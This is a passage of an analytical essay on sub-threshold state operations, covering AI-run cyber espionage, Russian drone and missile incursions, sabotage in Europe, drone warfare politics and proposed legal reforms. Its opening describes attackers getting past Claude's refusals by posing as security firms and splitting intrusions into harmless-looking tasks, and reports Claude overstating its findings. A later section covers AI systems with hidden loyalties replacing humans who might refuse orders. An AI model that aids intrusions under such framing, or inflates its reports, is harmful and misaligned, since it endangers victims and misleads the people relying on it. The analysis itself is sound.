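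Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A person entered a target, and copies of Claude then mapped the network, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the move from mapping a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take, which are the decisions a legal reviewer would most want to examine.

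AI still saved a lot of labour. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. If every four-hour job needs ten minutes of review, one operator could in principle keep 24 jobs going at once. A government that wanted to split a campaign into many small intrusions would need each one to take about this little human labour.

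Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got round this by claiming to work for security firms and by dividing each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The safeguards failed in the same way that a legal threshold fails when reviewers apply it to one act at a time. Anthropic noticed the campaign only because it went on for so long. The operators had to check Claude's results because it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

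Outside experts doubted parts of this account. Anthropic published no evidence for blaming China and no technical details that other defenders could use to look for the same group. Some researchers told Ars Technica that they found the 80–90% figure hard to believe, because the same models had been much less useful to them. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which had given the peak rate as thousands of requests per second instead of several. The company sells AI for cyber defence and stood to gain from an alarming story, although this one was also embarrassing because the attackers had used its own product. It seems credible that AI did most of the routine work, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

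The campaign was espionage, so it stayed below the thresholds for force and intervention. Anthropic closed the accounts and told the authorities and the affected organisations. No government appears to have retaliated publicly.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Criminals were soon using AI on a larger scale. Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking, financially motivated attacker used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls (devices that guard a network's edge) in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker relied on exposed login pages and weak passwords, and moved on when a network was well defended. AI made a low-skilled attacker much more productive but did not make the attacks much better.

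On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

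Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is an increase from fewer than seven a day to about 52. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has established how many. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports.

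Attackers who use cheap models and resold accounts are more likely to be criminals than major intelligence services, which can afford their own systems. But a wave of crime can help a government hide its own campaign. Investigators who face 52 breaches a day are less likely to notice that five of them belong to one foreign campaign.

AI companies have also found more misuse by looking for it. A catalogue of cyber threats lists 37 groups under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, compared with one for the 2025 espionage campaign. The increase is partly due to the later report's broader scope, so it does not measure how fast attacks grew.

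AI supported older techniques in the clearest published cases of state-linked use in 2026. In October, OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators set up a front research centre in Latin America with apparently unwitting local staff, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

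### Drones over Poland and the Baltic states

About 20 Russian drones flew into Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025, and allied jets shot down four of them, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back*. In a 2025 statement, NATO credited Polish F-16s, Dutch F-35s, an Italian surveillance aircraft and German Patriot missile units, among others. Graef and Oliker note in *A Three-Body Problem* that this was the first time the alliance had destroyed Russian drones over a member's territory.

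Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which any member can do when it thinks its territory or security is threatened. According to NATO (2025), three armed Russian MiG-31 fighters spent more than ten minutes in Estonian airspace on 19 September, which led to the second Article 4 meeting in two weeks.

No member invoked Article 5, under which an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Nobody had died, and Polish officials said that many of the drones were unarmed decoys. The allies instead sent more aircraft and air defences to the eastern flank in an operation called Eastern Sentry. The *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on recent airspace violations by Russia*, reproduced by Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also reserved the right to respond "in the manner, timing, and domain of our choosing", which let the allies avoid saying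 how many drones they would tolerate.

Polish ministers blamed Russia at once, and the main dispute was about intent. Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine called the incursion a "deliberate and coordinated strike" (Arms Control Association, *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*). Russia has denied targeting NATO states (The Star, *Russian airspace breaches show need to boost NATO eastern flank air defence*, 2026). The conflict-data organisation ACLED (2025) had recorded only four earlier incidents in Poland in the whole war. About 20 drones in one night are therefore hard to explain as ordinary straying, although jamming could have diverted several at once.

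In Romania the evidence points more towards accidents. Russia often attacks Ukrainian ports just across the Danube. According to Good Morning America (2026), there were nine recorded violations of Romanian airspace and 28 Russian attacks near the border in 2025, and seven violations and 25 attacks in 2026 up to 28 April. Both periods had about one violation for every three or four attacks, as one would expect if Russia was attacking the ports more often and a steady share of its drones went astray. Intent can also matter legally, and *Drones Over Europe* (van Benthem and Schmitt, 2026) discusses how the ban on force applies to unintended harm. The Kyiv Independent reports that one Russian drone hit a residential building in Romania and injured two people.

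Every count shows an increase, but the totals depend on what researchers included. Fortune (2026) published a count of four Russian violations of NATO airspace in 2022, five in 2023, six in 2024 and 18 in 2025, including drones whose origin nobody could confirm. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) lists nine incidents in the three Baltic countries in 2025 and at least 15 in 2026 by late May. According to OODA Loop, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, counted 144 incidents with suspicious drones over a dozen European countries between August 2024 and February 2026. Some of those drones may not have been Russian.

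NATO's Baltic air patrol first opened fire on 19 May 2026, when a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia. A French jet shot down another over Latvia on 8 June. Both were stray Ukrainian drones, according to InternetUA's *Винищувачі НАТО отримали дозвіл збивати повітряні цілі* (2026).

AI seems to have contributed little or nothing to these incursions. The long-range drones that Russia launches in large numbers mostly fly to coordinates their crews set beforehand. Ukrainian officials have found AI processors in some newer models, but no public evidence connects those to the flights into NATO territory. The absence of a pilot mattered more. Russia can blame a stray drone on jamming, and there is no pilot to capture and question. But the absence of a pilot also makes it easier to decide to shoot a drone down. In September 2025 NATO destroyed drones over Poland, yet it only escorted the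 MiG-31s out of Estonia. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, explained that the jets had posed no immediate threat, according to Ahram Online's *NATO warns Russia to stop air violations over eastern members*.

### How NATO changed its rules on shooting

For 22 years, allied jets policed the airspace of the Baltic states, and any decision to fire went through national governments. At a summit in Ankara in July 2026, NATO turned this into an air defence mission. NATO's top commander in Europe now holds the authority to fire and can delegate it down to the pilot, according to Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*. Each country may still restrict what its own jets do. Estonia had sought the change since the MiG-31 incident. *Foreign Minister Tsahkna in Ankara* (2026), from Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the change allows "active defensive operations".

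NATO's new Baltic air defence mission began in August, Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026) reports. By mid-September, Italian jets on the mission had shot down two drones, one over Latvia and one over Lithuania. Großwald's *Russian Drone and Missile Incursions into NATO Territory* reports that Poland changed its rules on 1 October so that commanders can order a shoot-down from radar and intelligence data without anyone seeing the target. Allied fighters first shot down a drone in Romania in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Romania shoots down drone in airspace incursion for first time*. By 17 October the total there had reached six, all destroyed by crewed fighters. A decoy drone may cost around $10,000 and the missile that destroys it several hundred thousand, so a successful interception can cost the defender far more than the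 attacker.

Repeated small incursions thus led NATO to remove one of its own review thresholds. Consulting a national government took minutes that a pilot chasing a drone might not have, but it also let an elected official ask whether the target was hostile. That question matters in practice because the first two drones that the Baltic patrol shot down came from a friendly country.

A Russian Kh-101 cruise missile came down near the village of Tarnawa-Kolonia in Poland on 30 July 2026. NATO's members met on 12 August to discuss this and other violations, which NATO (2026) condemned. But no member publicly invoked Article 4, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 122 · Tolerance for Risk, Article 4 Unused*, although Poland had done so over the drones a year earlier.

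On 20 November more weapons fell in southeastern Poland, about 35 km from European troops training for a possible postwar mission in Ukraine. PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026) initially reported two missiles and a suspected drone. ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) reported that by December the count was three missiles, which Polish prosecutors traced to a factory in Dubna, Russia. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the incident was probably a provocation.

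Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, has argued that shooting down an approaching missile over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, "would qualify as self-defense". NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said on 1 December that the allies had no consensus on this. B.T.'s *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (2026) explains that Russia could take such a shootdown as a sign that NATO was actively entering the war. The allies seem to disagree much more about that risk than about the law.

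### Sabotage by cheap recruits

In *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (2025), Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Bart Schuurman of Leiden University counted six, 13 and 44 for the same years. By December 2025 the Associated Press had documented 145 incidents since the invasion of Ukraine, using a looser definition of disruption. These counts depend on officials blaming Russia, so they miss any sabotage, such as a warehouse fire, that investigators ruled an accident, and they may include some ordinary crimes.

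In May 2026 the leaders of NATO's eastern members condemned Russian sabotage and cyberattacks in a joint statement. On 2 December Sikorski accused Russia of sending "saboteurs, death squads, and of late drones and armed cruise missiles", according to ABC News' *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles, drones before they land* (2026).

Most of the known saboteurs were amateurs. European governments had expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats by late 2024, and the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service said the great majority of them were spies. After the expulsions began, Russian handlers recruited strangers through messaging apps. Lithuanian prosecutors said two teenagers agreed to set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 for €10,000 and a used BMW.

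The strongest evidence comes from cases tested in court. In March 2024 a group of British men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had taken the job on Telegram from the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation that worked for the state. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 17 years. The case also suggests that human proxies, like AI systems, can exceed their instructions. According to messages that prosecutors put before the court, Earl's contact complained that the group had started the fire before getting approval.

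No single fire came close to an armed attack, and it's hard to prove that a government controlled a teenager who set one. European states therefore treated the attacks mainly as crimes, but their diplomatic responses grew stronger. Poland closed Russia's consulates one after another. After an explosion on a railway line to Ukraine in November 2025, it ordered the last one, in Gdańsk, to close and sent soldiers to guard infrastructure. A year later, Estonia was shutting its border with Russia.

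No well-documented case of sabotage depended on AI. Handlers could use language models to approach more recruits in better Polish or German, but a person must still carry out the attack. The campaign also shows that, even before AI agents, states could split up the work by recruiting plenty of cheap unskilled labour through a messaging app, though they had little cheap skilled labour.

### Why the attackers stopped where they did

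| Campaign | Why it drew no forceful response | How the target responded | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Iran did not know that it was under attack | Repairs and, allegedly, cyberattacks on others | None, only fixed rules |
| 2025 espionage | Copying data breaks no general rule of international law | Closed accounts and warnings to victims | Most of the tactical work |
| Drones and missiles | Little harm, disputed intent and fear of war | Consultations, more air defence and looser rules on shooting | Little or none known |
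| Sabotage in Europe | Small acts by deniable recruits | Prosecutions, closed consulates and guards | Little or none known |

Legal thresholds seem to explain the victims' conduct better than the attackers'. Stuxnet's makers were apparently willing to use force in the legal sense as long as nobody found out. No public evidence suggests that Russian planners fit their operations to a definition of "armed attack", and its vagueness would make that difficult. The vagueness was more useful to NATO, whose members could choose a response they were willing to carry out without having to decide whether 20 drones were an attack.

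The sabotage campaign offers the clearest sign that fear of retaliation restrained an attacker. In July 2024 parcels with hidden incendiary devices caught fire at depots in Germany, Britain and Poland, and investigators suspected a rehearsal for fires aboard cargo planes. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that US officials had warned President Putin's aides that the United States would hold Russia responsible if a plane came down. The fires apparently stopped, at least for a time. But police had also arrested several suspects, so the warning may not have been the reason.

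The attackers' limited ability held back at least two of the four campaigns. The AI-run espionage failed against most of its targets, and the hired arsonists kept getting caught. Better AI would directly reduce this limit on espionage, but it would help much less with arson. It would not obviously change how much an attacker fears retaliation, unless it also made the attacker harder to identify.

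These cases are not a fair sample, because any campaign that AI helped a state hide completely would be missing. Researchers found Stuxnet because it spread too far, Anthropic found the 2025 campaign because the attackers had rented Anthropic's model, and British police caught arsonists who had left their orders on a phone.

### Did repeated small acts provoke a stronger response?

The incursions over Poland and the Baltic states led to a stronger response from NATO. The allies held consultations in September 2025, and within about a year NATO pilots had standing authority to fire. The response was still entirely defensive. Allied jets shot at what crossed the border but did not attack the launch sites in Russia. NATO has not publicly treated the series of incursions as one armed attack, although its leaders accepted in 2021 that a series of cyber operations could count as one. Estonia's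 foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, wants the allies to set red lines, warning that otherwise "we will have the next level".

The response to sabotage grew more slowly, and the response to espionage hardly grew at all. This is probably partly because espionage does less harm, but visibility matters too. Everyone in Poland could see the drone wreckage, and a defence ministry could plot all the drones on one map. A company that discovers an intruder sees only its own network and may prefer to keep quiet. AI has so far increased the number of attacks most in cyberspace, where victims have the most trouble recognising that many small acts belong to one campaign.

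## Do operations that risk fewer people meet less political resistance?

A government that attacks another country may face resistance at home even when no law requires a vote. Voters may punish leaders for dead soldiers or higher taxes, and legislators may cut off funding. If this resistance depends mainly on danger, cost and visibility, a government could avoid much of it by choosing remote, cheap and secret operations.

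Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens with a say over war would hesitate to start one, because they would have to fight in it and pay for it. The political scientist John Mueller later found in polls on the Korean and Vietnam wars that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. Support therefore fell as much when casualties rose from 100 to 1,000 as when they rose from 10,000 to 100,000, which meant that much of the political damage came early. Other researchers think voters care more about whether a war seems likely to succeed than about casualties.

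### The case that drones weaken a restraint

Peter Singer, a specialist in military robotics then at the Brookings Institution, argued in *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?* (2012) that drones removed "the last political barriers to war". He thought the other barriers had already gone. During the Second World War, 85 million Americans bought war bonds worth $185 billion. By 2012 the United States had no draft, fewer than one adult in 200 served on active duty, and Congress had cut taxes for the rich during two wars. Politicians still had to explain American casualties to voters, but using uncrewed aircraft might avoid those casualties.

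Singer's best examples come from Libya. On 21 June 2011 Libyan government forces shot down an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, a Fire Scout. The capture of a crew would have been a political disaster, but the loss of the Fire Scout did not make the next day's newspapers. That October President Obama notified Congress that he had sent 100 soldiers to advise Ugandan forces, with orders not to fight. In the same week American drones carried out their 145th strike in Libya without authorisation from Congress. Singer supported most of the drone strikes of those years and objected only to how the government decided on them.

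Goldsmith and Waxman (2016), two law professors who had served in the George W. Bush administration, made a broader version of the argument in *The Legal Legacy of Light-Footprint Warfare*. They grouped drones with cyber operations and small teams of special forces, and argued that the public and Congress pay less attention to all three because they usually work out of public view, often from a distance, and with little risk to Americans. By the end of 2015, Obama had ordered roughly ten times as many drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia as Bush had. A leaked budget document recorded 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, although that figure may include espionage.

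Goldsmith and Waxman worried most about how politics and law interact. When voters and legislators pay less attention, restraint depends more on legal limits. But Obama's lawyers read those limits, including the one on "hostilities", as depending largely on ground troops and American casualties. The lack of ground troops and American casualties that kept an operation out of the news therefore also helped it avoid a vote in Congress.

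Goldsmith and Waxman also give a milder interpretation, that Congress and the public left Obama alone because they agreed with him. When they disagreed, low risk to Americans was not enough to prevent resistance. In 2013 Obama planned air strikes on Syria after its government used chemical weapons. The strikes would have endangered few Americans, but the public did not appear to support them. Obama asked Congress for authorisation, failed to get it and called off the strikes.

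### What Congress did about Obama's drone strikes

According to Ravert, Obama ordered roughly 500 drone strikes in eight years, and Congress held four hearings on them. A House oversight committee held two in the spring of 2010, and the House and Senate judiciary committees held one each in 2013. Members introduced bills to ban killing American citizens with drones and to stop the CIA from carrying out strikes. None passed, and Ravert concludes that no legislation resulted directly from the hearings.

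Congress reacted most strongly to the drone strike that killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen and al-Qaeda cleric, in Yemen in September 2011. Legislators repeatedly asked for the legal memos behind the strike, and the administration at first refused to hand them over. In March 2013 Senator Rand Paul held up the confirmation of a new CIA director by speaking for 13 hours, demanding to know whether the president claimed the power to kill a citizen on American soil. In 2016 President Obama ordered the government to publish yearly figures on strikes and civilian deaths, but President Trump revoked that requirement in 2019.

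Congress did add some oversight in December 2013, when it passed a defence act requiring the Pentagon to notify the defence committees after lethal or capture operations outside Afghanistan. But the requirement did not make the Pentagon seek approval, and it did not cover the CIA, which ran the campaign in Pakistan.

The record fits Singer's argument but does not prove it. Congress had authorised force against al-Qaeda in 2001, so many members thought they had already voted. Ravert attributes the weak oversight partly to disputes over what that authorisation covered and partly to committees that did not share information. Congress also did little to end the ground war in Afghanistan, where more than 2,000 American service members died.

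Congress's treatment of two recent campaigns also suggests that operations that risk fewer people meet less resistance. The boat strikes had killed no Americans when Ravert wrote, and every attempt in Congress to restrict them had failed. The war with Iran killed Americans, and both chambers voted to tell the president to stop it. But that war was also far larger and more expensive, so American deaths may not explain the difference.

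### Survey experiments on drones and ground troops

Experiments can separate the weapon from everything else about a war. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, recruited more than 3,000 Americans through an online labour market and gave each person one of 12 invented news stories about a planned US attack in Yemen. The stories varied the means (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and the purpose:

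- attacking terrorists
- punishing a state that threatened oil shipments
- stopping mass killings
- saving a government from overthrow

About 300 people read each version and then rated the attack on a four-point scale from strong disapproval to strong approval.

People supported drone strikes more than ground attacks for all four purposes, and more than strikes by piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. Replacing ground troops with drones changed support by about as much as it differed between men and women. Attacks on terrorists were the most popular whatever the weapon. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could create a majority in favor of an attack when the public is otherwise evenly divided, but that Singer's prediction was "probably too strong".

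Even that small effect may come from what readers assumed. People told that the government has chosen drones may guess that the target area is too dangerous for soldiers, and so imagine a different war from people told about ground troops. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) repeated the design in three experiments but told readers that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. Support for drones and ground troops no longer differed.

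*Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) found that Europeans were very slightly more supportive of an attack by drones than of one by paratroopers. The study surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany in 2022 about a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases. On a seven-point scale, average support was 3.77 for paratroopers and 4.00 for drones, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations. Reminding people that drones put no soldiers at risk raised average support only to 4.06. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a random person who read about drones would be more supportive than a random person who read about paratroopers about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the weapon made no difference. In Germany, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from chance.

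When Alparone and colleagues told people that drone strikes had often killed civilians, support fell by more than a point, over four times the gap in support between drones and paratroopers. If voters react this way outside surveys, a government gains more by keeping civilian deaths out of the news than by keeping its own soldiers safe. This supports Goldsmith and Waxman's point about visibility more than their point about casualties.

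People in these experiments read one short story and answered at once. Real voters hear months of argument from politicians, and they may not care about casualties until soldiers start dying. The experiments are therefore better evidence about support for starting an attack than about patience with a long war, where Mueller found the effect of casualties. They also measure voters' opinions, not leaders' expectations. A president who believes that using drones won't hurt him politically may order more strikes even if voters hardly care which weapon he uses.

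### Would autonomous weapons be more popular?

Walsh and Schulzke doubted that more autonomy would raise support by protecting soldiers, because drone pilots are already far from the battlefield. Newer evidence suggests that it could lower support. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". In every country, they rated the defence system least appropriate.

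People were more accepting of AI that identifies targets for air strikes or suggests ways to attack. Those who thought AI was good for society were the most supportive of military AI in general, followed by those with hawkish foreign policy views. Moral objections to lethal autonomous weapons mostly did not extend to other military uses of AI. Jungherr and colleagues also cite Horowitz and Maxey's finding that some opposition to autonomous weapons depends on how well people expect them to work, so it might fade if the weapons performed well.

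The survey covered types of technology, not a particular war, so it cannot show whether autonomy would turn voters against an attack they would otherwise favour. But the results do give governments a reason to keep a person formally in charge, because voters may object much less to an officer who hastily approves each target than to a machine that fires by itself.

### What happens when someone shoots down a drone?

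Uncrewed aircraft could also make conflicts less likely to escalate. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of air strikes.

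Cases like these differ in many ways, so Lin-Greenberg tested the idea with wargames in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams. Each team acted as a US planning staff and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a similar crewed plane for the other three, with all four people aboard killed.

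All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven games is a small sample, but if three teams would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, the chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed games was only 1 in 35.

The recorded discussions help explain the result. Players who lost a drone joked about sending Katunia the bill, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players in this group still worried about looking weak, so they proposed diplomatic protests, shows of force or fighter escorts for later flights. Teams that lost a crew talked about deterring further attacks and recovering the bodies, even at the risk of a wider conflict.

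The crew always died in the wargames, so the results cannot show whether players were reacting to the deaths or to the attack on a crewed plane. A survey of 158 US military officers separated the two by including a case in which the pilot was rescued. Officers still chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of the crewed plane. Neither the wargames nor the survey included an elected president facing angry voters, and the wargame players knew that no real war would follow.

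This restraint may have limits. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones. Opponents may also shoot down more drones if they expect no retaliation, as Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame. In 2025, NATO was likewise more willing to shoot at Russian drones than at crewed Russian jets.

Something similar seems to apply to cyberattacks. In survey experiments published in 2019 by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a hypothetical cyberattack on the United States than against a conventional attack, even when they considered the two comparable in magnitude. This suggests that voters in the attacked country may put less pressure on their government to retaliate against a cyberattack, in addition to any advantage the attacking government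 has with its own voters.

### Fewer deaths per operation, more operations

Defenders of light-footprint warfare argue that it replaces invasions and occupations, which kill far more civilians than drones do. Under Obama, the number of US troops in Afghanistan fell from almost 100,000 to fewer than 10,000 while drone strikes elsewhere multiplied. Walsh and Schulzke add that easier intervention could be good if it let governments stop a massacre they would otherwise have ignored.

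An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, objects that precision strikes save lives only if the alternative was conventional force. The United States would probably not have invaded many of the places where it used drones, so the right comparison may be with arrests, help for local police or no action at all.

Each strike can therefore kill fewer people while the total rises, as in this example with invented figures.

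| What the government does | Operations | Deaths in each | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights a ground war | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Bombs from crewed aircraft | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Uses drones for the same 20 strikes | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Orders more strikes because drones make them easier | 80 | 4 | 320 |

Drones reduce deaths per strike by 60%, but they cause more deaths in total than crewed bombing once the government orders more than 50 strikes. Even 320 deaths are far fewer than a ground war would cause. Two people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether drones saved lives, if one thinks drones prevented an invasion and the other thinks they replaced a few air raids.

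The same reasoning applies to escalation. If losing a drone is a tenth as likely to start a war as losing a pilot, but a government loses twenty times as many drones, the overall danger doubles.

The number of extra operations that drones cause is the hardest figure to estimate. Lin-Greenberg cites studies in which American presidents, national security officials and voters were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. But without drones, Obama might have ordered many of the same strikes from piloted planes. The tenfold increase in drone strikes under him also reflects better drones, a larger fleet and a deliberate change of strategy.

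### People who can refuse or leak

Large operations also need many people, any of whom can object. Soldiers can refuse an order, analysts can complain to an inspector, and clerks can call a journalist. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed the next day.

Leaks have been a slower check. In March 1969 President Nixon began secretly bombing Cambodia with B-52s, and the military filed false reports that placed the targets in South Vietnam. The New York Times reported the raids that May, but Congress barely reacted. Four years later, in July 1973, Hal Knight, a former Air Force major who had run a radar site, told a Senate committee that he had burned the real records. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution less than four months after his testimony.

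Drones carry no pilot but still need many people to operate them. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator in the air around the clock took at least 168 people, compared with fewer than 100 for an F-16 fighter. Many of the 168 watched and analysed video. Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, leaked documents on the drone programme that journalists published in 2015. The documents showed that during five months of one operation in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten of the people killed in air strikes were not the intended targets.

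AI could affect the risk of leaks more than it affects casualties, because it can take over tasks such as analysing video and sorting intelligence. Suppose each person who knows about a secret operation has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 50 people, it is about 5% within a year and 39% over ten years. The chance might fall further if the government kept only its most loyal staff.

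Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, give the most developed version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even dictators have needed soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, so enough refusals could stop a seizure of power. If AI systems could do that work, a small group would need fewer people to cooperate. They worry about systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties that inspectors cannot detect, and a few people with sole access to the most capable AI.

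The argument about seizing power at home applies only partly to sub-threshold action abroad. A coup is openly illegal, so its leaders have to expect refusals. Sub-threshold operations usually come with a legal opinion that approves them, and most staff will accept it. Small cyber operations may also already need only a few dozen people. AI would therefore matter most to campaigns that are now too large to keep secret, such as hundreds of intrusions at once or surveillance files on a whole city.

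Human refusal has never been a very reliable check on state action. Many armies have carried out unlawful orders, and thousands of people can keep a secret for years when they believe in the work or fear prison. Replacing these people with AI would remove a check that often fails but is sometimes the only one outsiders have.

Developers could try to build refusal into the software. Forethought recommends training AI systems not to assist coups and having auditors check them for hidden loyalties. But the hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 got around its refusals. A government that buys AI for "any lawful use" can also insist that the system follow the government's lawyers' reading of the law. Even if a system refuses an order, it has no obvious way to report it to a senator unless someone has provided one.

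A smaller staff does not guarantee secrecy, because software keeps records. Hal Knight knew about the raids his own radar site had guided, but an engineer who maintains the agents behind a campaign might have access to the logs of every intrusion, and could copy them all in an afternoon. A government could restrict that access, but fewer people would then be able to notice when the agents went wrong.

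## How could the thresholds be redrawn?

If an operation escapes both legal review and public opposition because it endangers no soldiers, one remedy is to change what the law measures. Legislators and scholars have proposed six main changes:

- measure harm to the target instead of danger to a state's own forces
- count a campaign as a whole
- approve a class of AI system before its first use
- make permissions expire
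- keep records for later review by outsiders
- regulate the analysis of data as well as its collection

Many of the American proposals are bills, and none had become law by early December 2026.

### Where the bills stand

The AI proposals have their best chance in the defence act, which Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June and reported it as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The draft would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law and set up "a centralized incident reporting repository", according to Breaking Defense (2026). Liang traces most of the AI text to a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Substantial parts also come from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, whose *S. 4682* (2026) concerns human judgment in autonomous weapons.

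The House passed its own version, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) finds efforts in both versions to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate's text was still the committee's draft in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

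On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, moved to attach the defence act to a stopgap spending bill, which Congress must pass by 11 December to avoid a government shutdown. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, report that Thune thought the text might be released that weekend. Negotiators can drop anything that only one chamber adopted, so the Senate committee's AI rules may not survive.

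The separate bills are in a weaker position. None appears to have received a vote, and all lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Measure harm to the target

The most complete text of this kind is Representative Peter DeFazio's *War Powers Amendments of 2021* (H.J.Res. 29), which would have replaced the War Powers Resolution. It defined hostilities to include any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by US forces, even remotely or intermittently. The definition applied regardless of "the extent to which the mission exposes United States Forces to risk of casualty".

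The resolution also defined "United States Forces" to include employees and contractors of every federal agency, and the "capabilities" they use for a military objective. A CIA drone, a contractor's intrusion and an autonomous patrol boat would all have counted.

Under H.J.Res. 29, a president could use force without a vote only to repel an armed attack, forestall an imminent one or evacuate Americans. A threat would be imminent only if it left "no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". The earlier hypothetical campaign, with a strike every two and a half days for 100 days, could hardly meet that test, so all 40 strikes would need Congress's approval. Even if the armed group had attacked US forces first, the president could use force for only 30 days without a vote. That allows at most 13 strikes, compared with 25 under the broad reading of current law.

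The definition's main weakness is its breadth. It also covered intelligence sharing, mid-air refuelling and "acts that violate the sovereignty of a foreign country". Governments disagree about which network intrusions violate sovereignty, so the same dispute would have arisen over what the American law covered. Giving an ally satellite images for its war could have required a vote within 30 days. The president would also have had to name the target country in an unclassified report, which would have exposed secret cyber operations. A president might well ignore such a law.

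In July 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed a narrower definition of hostilities in their National Security Powers Act. It covered lethal or potentially lethal force, however remote or intermittent, but left out covert actions meant to have only non-kinetic effects. The drone strikes would have counted, but a CIA operation that corrupted a port's scheduling data would not have. Both proposals lapsed with that Congress in January 2023.

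### Count the campaign as a whole

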